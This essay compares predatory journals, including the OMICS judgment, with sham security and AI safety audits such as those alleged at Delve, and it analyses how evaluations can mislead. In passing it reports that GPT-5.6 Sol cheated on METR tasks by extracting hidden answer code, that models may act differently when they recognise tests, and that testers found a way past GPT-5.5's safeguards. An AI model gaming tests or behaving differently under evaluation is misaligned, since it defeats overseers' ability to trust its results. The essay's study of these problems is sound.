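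| Listing in Medline and PubMed Central | Neither index included any of its journals, and the US National Library of Medicine had asked it to stop claiming a connection. |

Many of OMICS's emails inviting submissions didn't mention a fee, and some authors learned of one only after OMICS had accepted their paper. When they tried to withdraw it, OMICS sometimes ignored them and kept demanding payment. They couldn't submit the paper to another journal while OMICS held on to it.

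The court ordered OMICS and two related companies, along with their owner, Srinubabu Gedela, to pay $50,130,811, which was their revenue from journals and conferences between August 2011 and July 2017, minus refunds. OMICS objected that the figure included returning authors who were "demonstrably unconfused". The district court replied that OMICS had given no evidence for this, and that false claims about editors or indexing could fool the same author twice. The FTC didn't have to show that each author had believed the claims, so the $50 million is poor evidence of how many authors OMICS fooled.

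The order also allows OMICS to sell quick, unreviewed publication to authors who want it. OMICS can't claim peer review unless outside experts evaluate the work, and it must tell authors clearly about fees and any lack of review. The money was meant to compensate paying authors rather than readers, so someone like Jane, the cancer patient who trusted an article in a predatory journal, would have had no claim to it.

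The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the judgment in September 2020. One of the three judges wanted to reconsider the part of the award for conferences, because the FTC had found false advertising for only 60 of the 100 conferences it sampled. In 2021 the Supreme Court decided, in a case about a different company, that the section of the law behind the OMICS award allows only injunctions, not money, as a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice recounts. The appeals court had already ruled that OMICS forfeited that argument by never raising it. Public Citizen's *9th Circuit* describes a later decision in which the same court refused to undo another old award on this ground.

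The OMICS judgment therefore probably stands, but the FTC would have to go through administrative proceedings before it could get money from the next predatory publisher. It is unclear how much OMICS paid. Gedela filed papers in the summer of 2017 to dissolve the three companies, and OMICS went on sending invitations that didn't mention fees even after the court issued a preliminary injunction that September.

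### Victims or customers?

The FTC's case treats authors as victims, and some clearly were. Aline Noutcha, a biologist at the University of Port Harcourt in Nigeria, submitted a mosquito study to a journal whose publisher's website didn't mention fees. After accepting it, the journal asked for $150. Noutcha had no credit card, and a friend in the United States paid a reduced fee of $90. Her story, which Bohannon tells in *Science*, prompted his investigation.

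Shen and Björk think that most authors, unlike Noutcha, probably know what kind of journal they are dealing with and take a calculated risk that nobody who evaluates their CV will look closely. Shen and Björk didn't ask any authors, so this is an interpretation, but several of their findings fit it. Authors favoured the cheaper journals and came disproportionately from countries where universities reward "international" publication without checking its quality. For every 100 articles that Indian authors published in journals indexed in Web of Science, Shen and Björk estimated 277 in predatory ones. The figure was 6 for the United States and 1,580 for Nigeria, although the Nigerian figure is based on only about 20 sampled authors.

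These patterns have other explanations. A researcher who pays out of her own pocket will look for a low price whether or not she understands what she is buying. Researchers in poorer countries may also have fewer experienced colleagues to warn them. Florath cites a study which found that the researchers publishing in predatory biomedical journals were mostly young and from developing countries. They could have been inexperienced, under pressure to publish, or both. Experience doesn't seem to protect researchers completely. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* (Eykens, Guns and colleagues, 2019) found both early-career and senior researchers publishing in such journals in Flanders, Belgium.

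Refunds and reversed card payments at OMICS came to $609,289, only about 1.2% of revenue. This is weak evidence that authors knew what they were buying. One would expect more refunds if most authors had felt cheated, but OMICS resisted withdrawals, and an author who never discovers that the review was fake has no reason to ask for money back.

We could learn more from interviews about whether authors are deceived. Shen and Björk describe a study of 30 academics at two Nigerian universities, who found it hard to publish in Western journals while their administrators demanded international publications. These pressures explain why someone might knowingly use a bad journal, but the sample is too small and narrow to show what share of authors do, and nobody seems to have a reliable figure.

 

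An author who knows that the review is a formality can still be deceived about hidden fees or about where the journal is listed. He wants the article to pass as a real publication, so a false claim that PubMed Central lists the journal cheats him too. The claim of peer review misleads honest authors, but he may want the journal to make it because he can repeat it to his employer.

Warnings help authors like Noutcha, who would have gone elsewhere if she had known about the fee. They do little to deter an author who knows the journal is bad but expects a promotion committee to count the article. He will probably keep paying to publish in such journals until the committee starts checking them.

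## Could AI safety audits be sold the way predatory journals sell peer review?

Predatory journals grew because many researchers needed publications, their employers couldn't see the peer review and often checked only the journal's name, and almost anyone could start a journal. If an audit market has the same features, somebody can probably make money by selling sham audits, which reach a favourable conclusion regardless of the evidence.

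AI companies buy outside checks in two markets. Many ordinary vendors need a certificate or report to win business customers, while only a few frontier developers will need the yearly audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

| Condition | Predatory journals | Certificates for vendors | Audits of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many buyers who need the credential | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quality that outsiders can't see | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |
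| Easy entry for sellers | Yes | Partly, depending on the certificate | Easy on paper, probably hard in practice |
| Readers who check only the label | Often | Often | Unlikely |

### Certificates for ordinary vendors

*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026, reports that many vendors order a SOC 2 report on their security controls because a customer contract requires one. In June, Scytale, which sells compliance software, used billboards and an LED truck during New York Tech Week to tell start-ups that their prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*). Scytale evidently expected many start-ups to be worried about losing deals this way, though an advertisement doesn't prove that they do lose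 them.

A SOC 2 report usually shows readers more of the checking than a journal article does. It lists the company's controls, how the auditor tested them and what the auditor concluded. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often several months. But readers don't see the underlying evidence. Vendors also share these reports only with specified parties, so outsiders can rarely compare one vendor's report with another's, and a copied report can go unnoticed.

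Entry is harder than in publishing, because only a licensed accounting firm can sign a SOC 2 report. Some software companies have therefore built networks of accounting firms, often small and sometimes with overseas operations. The software gathers the evidence and a firm in the network completes the examination. The Journal of Accountancy put the number of software vendors in the dozens and warned that a small number of accounting firms with few qualified staff could end up signing very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the magazine that any five reports from some suppliers would be the same except for the client's logo.

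O'Brien and the other accountants in the article compete with cheap suppliers, so they would have reason to complain even if the cheap reports were good. The software vendors argue that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants partly agree, since software that collects evidence directly from a client's systems can replace dozens of screenshots.

The last condition, that readers check only the label, holds for some customers. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes corporate buyers who demand a SOC 2 report, receive it and move on. He runs a company that sells software for managing vendor risk, so he benefits if buyers decide the report isn't enough.

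### What Delve sold

The closest documented parallel to predatory publishing in this market is the alleged fraud at Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports and certificates. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve advertised that AI could cut the work from months to days. Its products covered SOC 2, ISO 27001 (the international information-security standard) and HIPAA (the US law that protects health data).

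In late December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports. The email also claimed that Delve, rather than the auditors, was generating the reports. Kaushik wrote to clients that these claims were false and their reports were still valid. But he confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports.

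On March 19, 2026, someone who worked for one of those clients published a long investigation, *Delve*, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), after comparing notes with people at other client companies. It accused Delve of faking compliance and included the leaked files. The company denied the main accusations.

| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve wrote the reports, including the auditors' tests and conclusions | Delve doesn't issue reports, and independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions |
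| It supplied fabricated evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | The materials were standard templates |
| It sent nearly all clients to a few audit firms that signed without checking | Clients can choose their auditors, and firms in its network are widely used |

Delve gave the first answer in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The security advisory firm IANS summarised all three in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

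### The leaked reports

DeepDelver counted 575 leaked files: 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and the same grammatical mistakes appeared almost as often.

The 259 Type II reports are more damaging, because they should contain the results of an auditor's own tests at each company. According to DeepDelver, all 259 had identical tests and conclusions. They all recorded that the auditor couldn't test four particular controls:

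- the handling of security incidents, because there had been none
- the announcement of significant changes to key staff, because there had been none
- the deletion of a departing customer's data, because no customer had left
- cyber insurance, for which the conclusion discussed incidents and didn't mention whether the company was insured

The conclusion about security incidents had the same word missing in every report.

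Some of this could be innocent. Start-ups that use the same software may well describe their controls in the same words, and a small company can easily go a few months without a security incident. The result about staff changes is much harder to believe. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 90% chance of making no significant change during its audit period, the probability that none made one would be 0.9²⁵⁹, or about one in 700 billion. Even with a 99% chance each, it would be only about 7%.

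Other files suggest how this might have happened. Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had filled in the description of its own business. Somebody had typed strings such as "sdf" into the spreadsheet, apparently as a test, and the same letters appeared in the corresponding draft report. One draft had the cover of the audit firm Accorian but the licence number of a different firm, Accorp.

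These were drafts, so an auditor could have checked the evidence and rewritten the conclusions before signing. DeepDelver compared some of them with the final reports that clients had published. For a company called Ziina, the only difference DeepDelver found was the auditor's digital signature. Without this comparison, the leak would show only that Delve prepared unusually complete drafts.

After the December email, Delve published an article claiming that no two audit reports were the same. This may be literally true, since the reports had different company names, diagrams and signatures, but it doesn't explain why the auditors' results were the same.

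### The firms that signed

Delve's main defence is that somebody else was responsible for the audits. "We have never signed an audit report," the company said in a statement reproduced by Infinity Compliance. But DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and the audit firms signed them, so both statements could be true.

According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients over a six-month period went through one of two firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001. Delve described its auditors as US-based, but DeepDelver traced both firms to India and found what appeared to be mailbox or virtual-office addresses in the US. An Indian office is not evidence of a bad audit, but a client who had paid for a US firm could fairly object.

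DeepDelver contacted Gradient directly and, after some haggling, got an offer of less than $2,000 for ISO 27001 and SOC 2 together. At $100 an hour, that would pay for fewer than 20 hours of work, which is hardly enough to test a company's controls properly but plenty to sign a report that someone else had written.

Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy blog Development Corporate. The denial is hard to reconcile with DeepDelver's account, in which the leaked spreadsheet was called "Ongoing Accorp audits" and Accorp's licence number was already in the drafts. Accorp might mean only that it had no formal partnership with Delve, or one of the two accounts might be wrong.

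Delve, a software company, dealt with the client, and an audit firm signed the report, so each could blame the other if the report was worthless. Predatory journals have no close equivalent to this division of labour, because the publisher that takes the money also claims to have organised the review.

### What has happened since

Kaushik and Kocalar went further in a video on April 3, 2026, calling the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. DeepDelver is anonymous and was an unhappy customer, so readers have good reason to be careful with the personal parts of the story. The files are better evidence because other people can repeat the comparison.

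Several of Delve's business partners reacted quickly. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed the company from its directory, which Kocalar described as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Insight Partners, which had led a $32 million investment in Delve, deleted posts about it and later restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. The clients Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc. These companies may only have wanted to distance themselves from a scandal, so their reactions are weak evidence that the allegations are true.

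As of April 4, no regulator had begun formal action, according to Analytics Drift, and on May 21 Chio still described the allegations as unproven. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that a lawsuit over a data breach at another company, Mercor, names Delve as a co-defendant. That is a claim by the plaintiffs, not a court finding that Delve did anything wrong.

In May 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' professional body, responded to the wider problem without naming Delve or any audit firm. It alerted the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work to the risk that firms were producing SOC 2 reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such work doesn't meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If DeepDelver's description of the Delve reports is accurate, they would be unlikely to pass inspection.

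The AICPA also changed its guidance to inspectors, telling them that a single file is often not enough to detect the problem. Where they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may need to pick several audits, often about five, and compare the reports. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of inspections at firms that do SOC 2 work and help them choose which audits to examine.

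Separate ethics guidance from April covered auditors' relationships with software vendors. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warned auditors about depending on one vendor for most of their clients or letting a vendor set their deadlines. It also warned about packages in which the vendor sets the audit fee and advertising that promises a "100% pass rate". DeepDelver's company bought its audits as part of a package from Delve, which told the company that no client had ever failed.

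### Did Delve's customers know?

The customer experience DeepDelver describes resembles that of authors who publish in predatory journals. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2. When DeepDelver's company threatened to go to a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. DeepDelver says the customer got an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

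The software offered ready-made policies, a list of ten risks and minutes of board meetings, which the client could accept with a click. It also produced a public page listing the client's security measures before the client had done any work. DeepDelver's company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it didn't have time to rewrite them. When business customers sent questionnaires, Delve's software answered some of them with claims about measures that didn't exist, and DeepDelver's company noticed but said nothing.

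DeepDelver argues that Delve made clients complicit without their knowledge. That may be true of many clients, but DeepDelver's own company knew about at least some of the false statements and benefited from them for a while. The company had bought the service mostly because it was quick, and found Delve's list of well-known clients reassuring. This one account can't show how many other clients knew.

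Some large companies didn't open the false reports, but others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it couldn't answer honestly. A business that gives a vendor its data can lose a lot if the vendor is careless, so it has a stronger reason to check the audit than a committee counting publications has to check the journals.

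IANS pointed out that clients may also be liable if they relied on flawed certificates. Some of Delve's clients handle health records, so patients rely on the certificates too, although few will have heard of SOC 2.

### From security reports to AI audits

The Delve affair was mostly about security reports. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but even an honest one wouldn't show whether a vendor's chatbot gives dangerous advice or its hiring software discriminates. Several of Delve's best-known clients were AI companies, so the affair shows that AI companies buy cheap assurance, but it is not a case of someone selling a sham AI safety audit.

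Delve advertised support for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, in its listing on the online marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. By DeepDelver's count, the leaked files contained only SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 forms, so they don't show how Delve handled the AI standard.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 would in some ways be easier to fake than a SOC 2 report. Private certifiers issue the certificates, not the international body that publishes the standard, and they can operate without accreditation, which is a higher body's formal recognition that a certifier is competent and impartial. An unaccredited certifier may still do careful work, but a customer who sees only "ISO 42001 certified" on a website can't tell whether anyone has checked the certifier, or how thoroughly the certifier checked the company. The standard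 also covers how a company manages AI, so a company could meet it and still sell a model that performs badly.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an auditor can't sell a passing result. But an auditor who wanted to please the employer could still accept flattering data without asking where it came from.

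The market for vendor certificates is much more like predatory publishing than the other market is. It has many buyers in a hurry, sellers competing on speed and price, and readers who often want only to confirm that a certificate exists. A sham certificate could probably sell there today if customers started asking for AI safety certificates before they learned how to judge them.

### Why frontier developers are different

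A frontier developer would have a harder time hiding a sham audit, because few reports are published and outsiders can read each one closely. Illinois's vague competence rule might let almost anyone become an auditor, but a developer that hired an unknown firm would immediately have to explain why.

The developer would also gain little. In an invented example, a sham audit saves a developer $5 million in fees and staff time, but exposure would cost it $1 billion in lost customers, fines and lawsuits. The sham would lose the developer money on average if the chance of exposure were higher than 0.5% ($5 million ÷ $1 billion). If one of its models later caused a serious accident, lawyers and regulators would ask what the company knew when it published the favourable report. A developer in this position should therefore want an auditor who finds problems early.

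This argument depends on the developer expecting to pass. Suppose instead that an honest auditor would find a problem that delays a major release and costs the developer another $295 million. The sham now saves $300 million, so it pays off unless the chance of exposure is above 30%. Developers with something serious to hide therefore have the most reason to buy a sham. Managers may also care more about this year's release than about a scandal that might come after they have left.

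Close scrutiny might not expose a sham audit either. By DeepDelver's account, Delve's reports came to light because someone left a spreadsheet open, and the sham was evident because hundreds of the reports were so similar. A frontier developer's audit would be one of only a handful and written specifically for that company, so there would be nothing to compare it with. Employees would be more likely than outsiders to expose a sham, because some of them would know what the auditor had asked to see.

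Being a prominent company also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads its audit. One report in the Delve leak belonged to Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company. Unlike the other clients, Duos Edge had written its own detailed description of its systems. But DeepDelver alleges that the auditor's tests were the same as everyone else's, and that they covered only security, although Duos Edge claimed to have been audited against four more sets of criteria. However, SOC 2 reports go to selected readers, while Illinois will require AI developers to publish at least a redacted copy of their audit reports.

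A large developer that wants an easy audit also has a safer option than fraud. It can promise little and hire a respected firm to confirm, truthfully, that it kept its promises. It would then have little to fear from a leak.

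## How does a paid, superficial evaluation differ from a paid, superficial peer review?

Much of the difference between a superficial peer review and a superficial evaluation comes from what readers can check for themselves. A published article contains the work its reviewers should have checked, so even if they did nothing, a competent reader can still judge whether the argument is sound. An audit report only describes what the auditor should have checked, such as an unreleased model or a company's internal records, which the reader usually can't examine.

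| | Superficial peer review | Superficial evaluation or audit |
|---|---|---|
| What does the buyer get? | An article to list on a CV | A report or certificate to show customers, insurers or regulators |
| Who relies on it? | Hiring committees, researchers, sometimes patients | Customers, insurers, investors, regulators |
| Whom does it harm? | Honest rivals, employers, sometimes patients | Customers, the people their systems affect, honest rivals |
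| Can outsiders redo the check? | Largely, by reading the article | Sometimes for a public model, rarely for internal records |
| How long does the result hold? | The text stays the same | Until the system changes, perhaps within days |
| Who controls publication? | The journal, though the author can try another | Often the developer |
| Who is liable? | The publisher, perhaps, to its authors | Largely unsettled |

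### Who relies on the result

If a hiring committee counts an article that nobody properly reviewed, an honest rival may miss out on the job. Cases like Jane's, in which a bad article gives a cancer patient false hope, are more serious but probably rarer.

If an audit report is wrong, the product may go straight into use. A hospital that trusts a sham audit might connect an unreliable system to its patient records and harm patients who have never heard of the auditor.

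The hospital may also want the report for its own protection. Brundage and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in using frontier AI, and that a credible audit could help a customer show later that it took such care. This benefit also gives the customer a reason to keep a report on file without asking how the auditor produced it. A customer that does this is acting much like a university that counts articles without reading them.

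### Whether outsiders can redo the check

Peer reviewers normally judge what the author has written and don't repeat the experiment, so a qualified reader has roughly the same evidence as the reviewers. Any biologist could have caught the error in John Bohannon's fake cancer paper by looking at its graph. Neither rereading nor peer review works as well against an author who invents consistent data.

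Outsiders who evaluate an AI model depend on its developer for access. Researchers who probe models may lose that access or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Developers often cite internal red teaming, in which staff try to make a model misbehave, as evidence that it is safe. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, complains that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate those results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50% for replication by outsiders. Anthropic promises to publish key materials from its evaluations, but the policy doesn't require any third party to repeat the evaluations.

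Some secrecy is reasonable. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says evaluators should be as open as they can and let others replicate their work where feasible, but should also hold some things back, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in a summary. Test questions about chemical weapons could help an attacker, and questions that leak into a model's training data no longer test much. A sham auditor could give the same reasons for showing nobody its work.

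Brundage and colleagues suggest that a different auditor, with the full report and equivalent access, should be able to repeat the main steps of an audit. An auditor who expects this has a good reason to do the work properly. The public would still have to trust the auditors.

### How long the result holds

Even if later research shows that an article was wrong and the journal retracts it, a reader ten years later can still see the text that the reviewers approved.

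After an audit, the developer may update the AI model or the software around it, and customers may start using the system for something new. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. They want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and each finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold.

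These changes also give a careless auditor an excuse that the reviewer of a bad article doesn't have. Suppose a model does something dangerous in March that the auditor had ruled out in January. The auditor can suggest that a February update caused it, and outsiders will have trouble proving otherwise unless somebody kept the January version of the model.

### Who controls publication

A journal decides whether to publish an article. An unfavourable verdict can disappear in peer review too, because a rejected author can try another journal and readers will probably never learn about the rejection. But the author doesn't normally get to approve what the reviewers write.

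An AI developer sometimes controls what its paid evaluators can publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and their own work counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results.

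OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

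METR's account is unusually candid, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI abused its position. But a reader who saw only the approved text couldn't tell whether the developer had removed trade secrets or bad news. A less scrupulous evaluator might also not mention the approval.

### Who is liable

Readers had no claim to the money in the OMICS judgment, but auditors of financial statements can be liable for false assurance. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported one commenter's view that if AI auditors faced the same liability, their audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would make an auditor's conclusions easier to defend in court, but it might encourage auditors to avoid the questions that need judgement, which are often the important ones.

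Brundage and colleagues worry that too much liability could discourage auditors. An auditor is usually much smaller than the developer, and a lawsuit could cost it far more than it earned from the audit. It might refuse to examine the riskiest systems, or fear that a developer will sue over an honest but damaging report. They propose a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. They also warn against protecting auditors so broadly that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when something goes wrong.

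A sham auditor has little to fear from its client, which got the report it wanted. Any challenge would have to come from others who rely on the report, but they often have no contract with the auditor and may never learn what it skipped.

### How much a pass should reassure the reader

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to understand by counting cases.

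Suppose that 1,400 of 2,000 imaginary AI systems, or 70%, are sound and 600 are unsound. Someone who picks a system at random should be 70% confident that it is sound. If a real audit passes 95% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones, then auditing all 2,000 would pass 1,330 sound systems and 120 unsound ones. About 92% of the 1,450 systems that pass would be sound, so a pass would raise the reader's confidence from 70% to about 92%.

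Written as a formula, the calculation is:

P(sound, given a pass) = (0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.665 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.92

The numerator is the share of all systems that are sound and pass, and the denominator is the share of all systems that pass.

A sham audit passes every system. If half of the sound systems and half of the unsound ones go to sham auditors, the real auditors pass 665 sound and 60 unsound systems, while the sham auditors pass 700 sound and 300 unsound ones.

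| Audits | Sound systems that pass | Unsound systems that pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real | 1,330 | 120 | 92% |
| Half real, half sham | 1,365 | 360 | 79% |
| All sham | 1,400 | 600 | 70% |

If every audit is a sham, a pass leaves the reader's confidence at 70%, where it started. In the middle row, where some audits are real, a reader who can't tell which ones has to give every pass the same 79%. An honest developer that paid for a careful audit therefore gets less than half of the 22-point increase in confidence it would have earned if the reader could tell.

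The example assumes that sound and unsound systems are equally likely to go to a sham auditor. In practice, developers with something to hide have more reason to choose one. If all 600 unsound systems went to sham auditors, along with 400 sound ones, half the audits would still be shams. The passes would include 1,350 sound systems and 600 unsound ones, so confidence after a pass would be 69%. That is slightly lower than without an audit, because the only systems to fail would be 50 sound ones that real auditors had failed by mistake.

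### What readers can find out for themselves

The same numbers can apply to journals. Suppose that 70% of submitted articles are sound, that real peer review accepts 95% of sound articles and 20% of unsound ones, and that sham review accepts everything. Besides the journal's acceptance, a reader has the article itself as evidence. Suppose a competent reader finds a serious flaw in 60% of unsound articles and wrongly suspects one in 10% of sound articles.

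| Peer reviews | Confidence after acceptance | Confidence after the reader also finds no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| All real | 92% | 96% |
| Half real, half sham | 79% | 90% |
| All sham | 70% | 84% |

The 96% is probably too high, since a reader is likely to miss the same flaws that the reviewers missed. The 84% doesn't have this problem, because nobody reviewed those articles. If the reader finds a flaw in one of them, confidence falls to 28%. So reading an article is informative even when its peer review was completely fake.

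Someone who reads a sham audit report usually stays at 70%. The report may contain clues about the auditor, such as the identical wording in the leaked Delve reports, but the reader will find it much harder to tell from the report whether the system is sound.

Many people who rely on articles don't read them. A hiring committee that only looks at the CV also stays at 70%, and Jane couldn't have judged a paper on vitamin infusions by herself. But everyone can get the same text, so one expert who spots the flaw can point it out to everyone else. An expert who receives an audit report in confidence may not be free to do that.

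### How an honest evaluation can mislead

An evaluator can give readers the wrong impression without lying by testing very little. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives New York City's audits of hiring tools as an example, since the city's law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An auditor can calculate the required ratios correctly and still miss most of what makes a hiring tool unfair.

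Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for an audit at AAL-1, the lowest of their four assurance levels. In it, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing through the ordinary programming interface, that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This careful statement may have become "independent auditors found no cyber risk" by the time it reaches a customer. Financial auditors have long struggled with the same misunderstanding, because the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud.

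Articles can be narrow too, and newspapers regularly exaggerate them. But an article's methods and limits are in the same document as its conclusion, whereas a badge on a vendor's website normally appears without a description of what the audit covered.

An evaluator can also mislead by **making little effort**. Today's models can work through long tasks using tools, so their results depend heavily on the software around them and on how much work the tester lets them do, often measured in tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so even that result was a lower limit on what the model could do.

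A tester with a small budget could therefore report, truthfully, that a model had failed most of the hacking tasks. A lazy peer reviewer misses errors that are already in the article, whereas a lazy safety tester produces new evidence that looks reassuring, because a low score on a test for a dangerous ability is good news.

The same applies to tests of safeguards. According to OpenAI, experts at the UK institute found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied, and built software to apply it repeatedly. Someone who had tried only a few simple prompts might have concluded that the safeguards held.

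In the earlier example, suppose that every audit is real but the auditors make so little effort that they pass 60% of unsound systems instead of 20%. They would pass 1,330 sound systems and 360 unsound ones, so a system that passed would have a 79% chance of being sound. Weak but honest testing would therefore reduce confidence in a pass as much as replacing half of the audits with shams.

Even careful testing has problems. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) explains that frontier models can often recognise when they are being tested and might behave differently as a result, which no manuscript can do.

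A third way is to **choose which results appear**. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much room for choice there can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long a person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts.

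| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, as METR normally does | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. A less honest evaluator could have published only the low one to make the model look safe, or only the high one to make it look capable, and either estimate would have come from real data.

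A developer can also select among whole evaluations, publishing a favorable report and keeping quiet about the rest. Suppose it asks five real auditors to examine an unsound system, and each has a 20% chance of passing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The auditors would probably miss some of the same problems, which would lower the chance, but not below 20%.

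Authors do something similar when they submit a paper to one journal after another until one accepts it. But once the article is published, a reviewer who rejected it elsewhere can criticise it. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement might have to stay silent while the developer advertises a rival's report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results. This would make it harder to change the criteria afterwards, but would reveal unpublished audits only if the register were public.

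### When an evaluation is easier to check than a paper

This applies mainly to audits that need confidential access. Anyone can rerun some evaluations, and those are easier to check than most scientific papers. An outsider may be able to repeat a test on a public model with only the questions, the scoring code and a way to query it, whereas a laboratory study may take months of work, special equipment and new patients or animals to repeat.

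The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes evaluations that use repeatable methods and score each answer without direct human judgement. Another language model often does the scoring, so reproducing the result exactly also requires the same scoring model. Li and colleagues released their software and data, which other researchers can use to test newer models.

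Outsiders already do this kind of work without the developer's permission. METR evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 with no involvement from their developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* therefore goes too far in arguing that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by companies or by assessors that companies select.

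DeepSeek publishes the weights of these models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can keep a copy. The copy stays the same, just as an article does, and a sceptic can repeat the test years later. A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can change or withdraw it at any time.

An accurate rerun can make up for sham audits. In the example with 2,000 systems, suppose every paid audit is a sham, but an outsider reruns a test that is as accurate as a real audit. A system that passes the rerun has a 92% probability of being sound, the same as if the original auditor had been honest. If the outsider publishes the result, other readers benefit too.

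Cost limits how often this happens. A few hundred short questions are cheap to run, but long tasks can be expensive. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, a run with 100 million tokens would cost $500, and 100 such runs would cost $50,000. An audit would cost much more. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 even at AAL-1, so few outsiders would pay for a second audit even if the developer let them in.

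Making a test easy to rerun can also make it easier to game. Once the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat memorised answers. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written questions where possible, but outsiders can't rerun a test if its questions are private.

Rerunning an evaluation on a public model also covers only what the public can use. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual restrictions. An outsider with only the released model could not repeat the work that relied on this access. Testing a released model doesn't reveal whether its developer protects the weights from theft or whether managers ignored a warning from their own safety staff.

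## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Readers can rarely repeat an audit, so they depend on the auditor having a reason to be honest. The audited company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, said they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. A strict auditor can therefore lose clients even if nobody offers a bribe.

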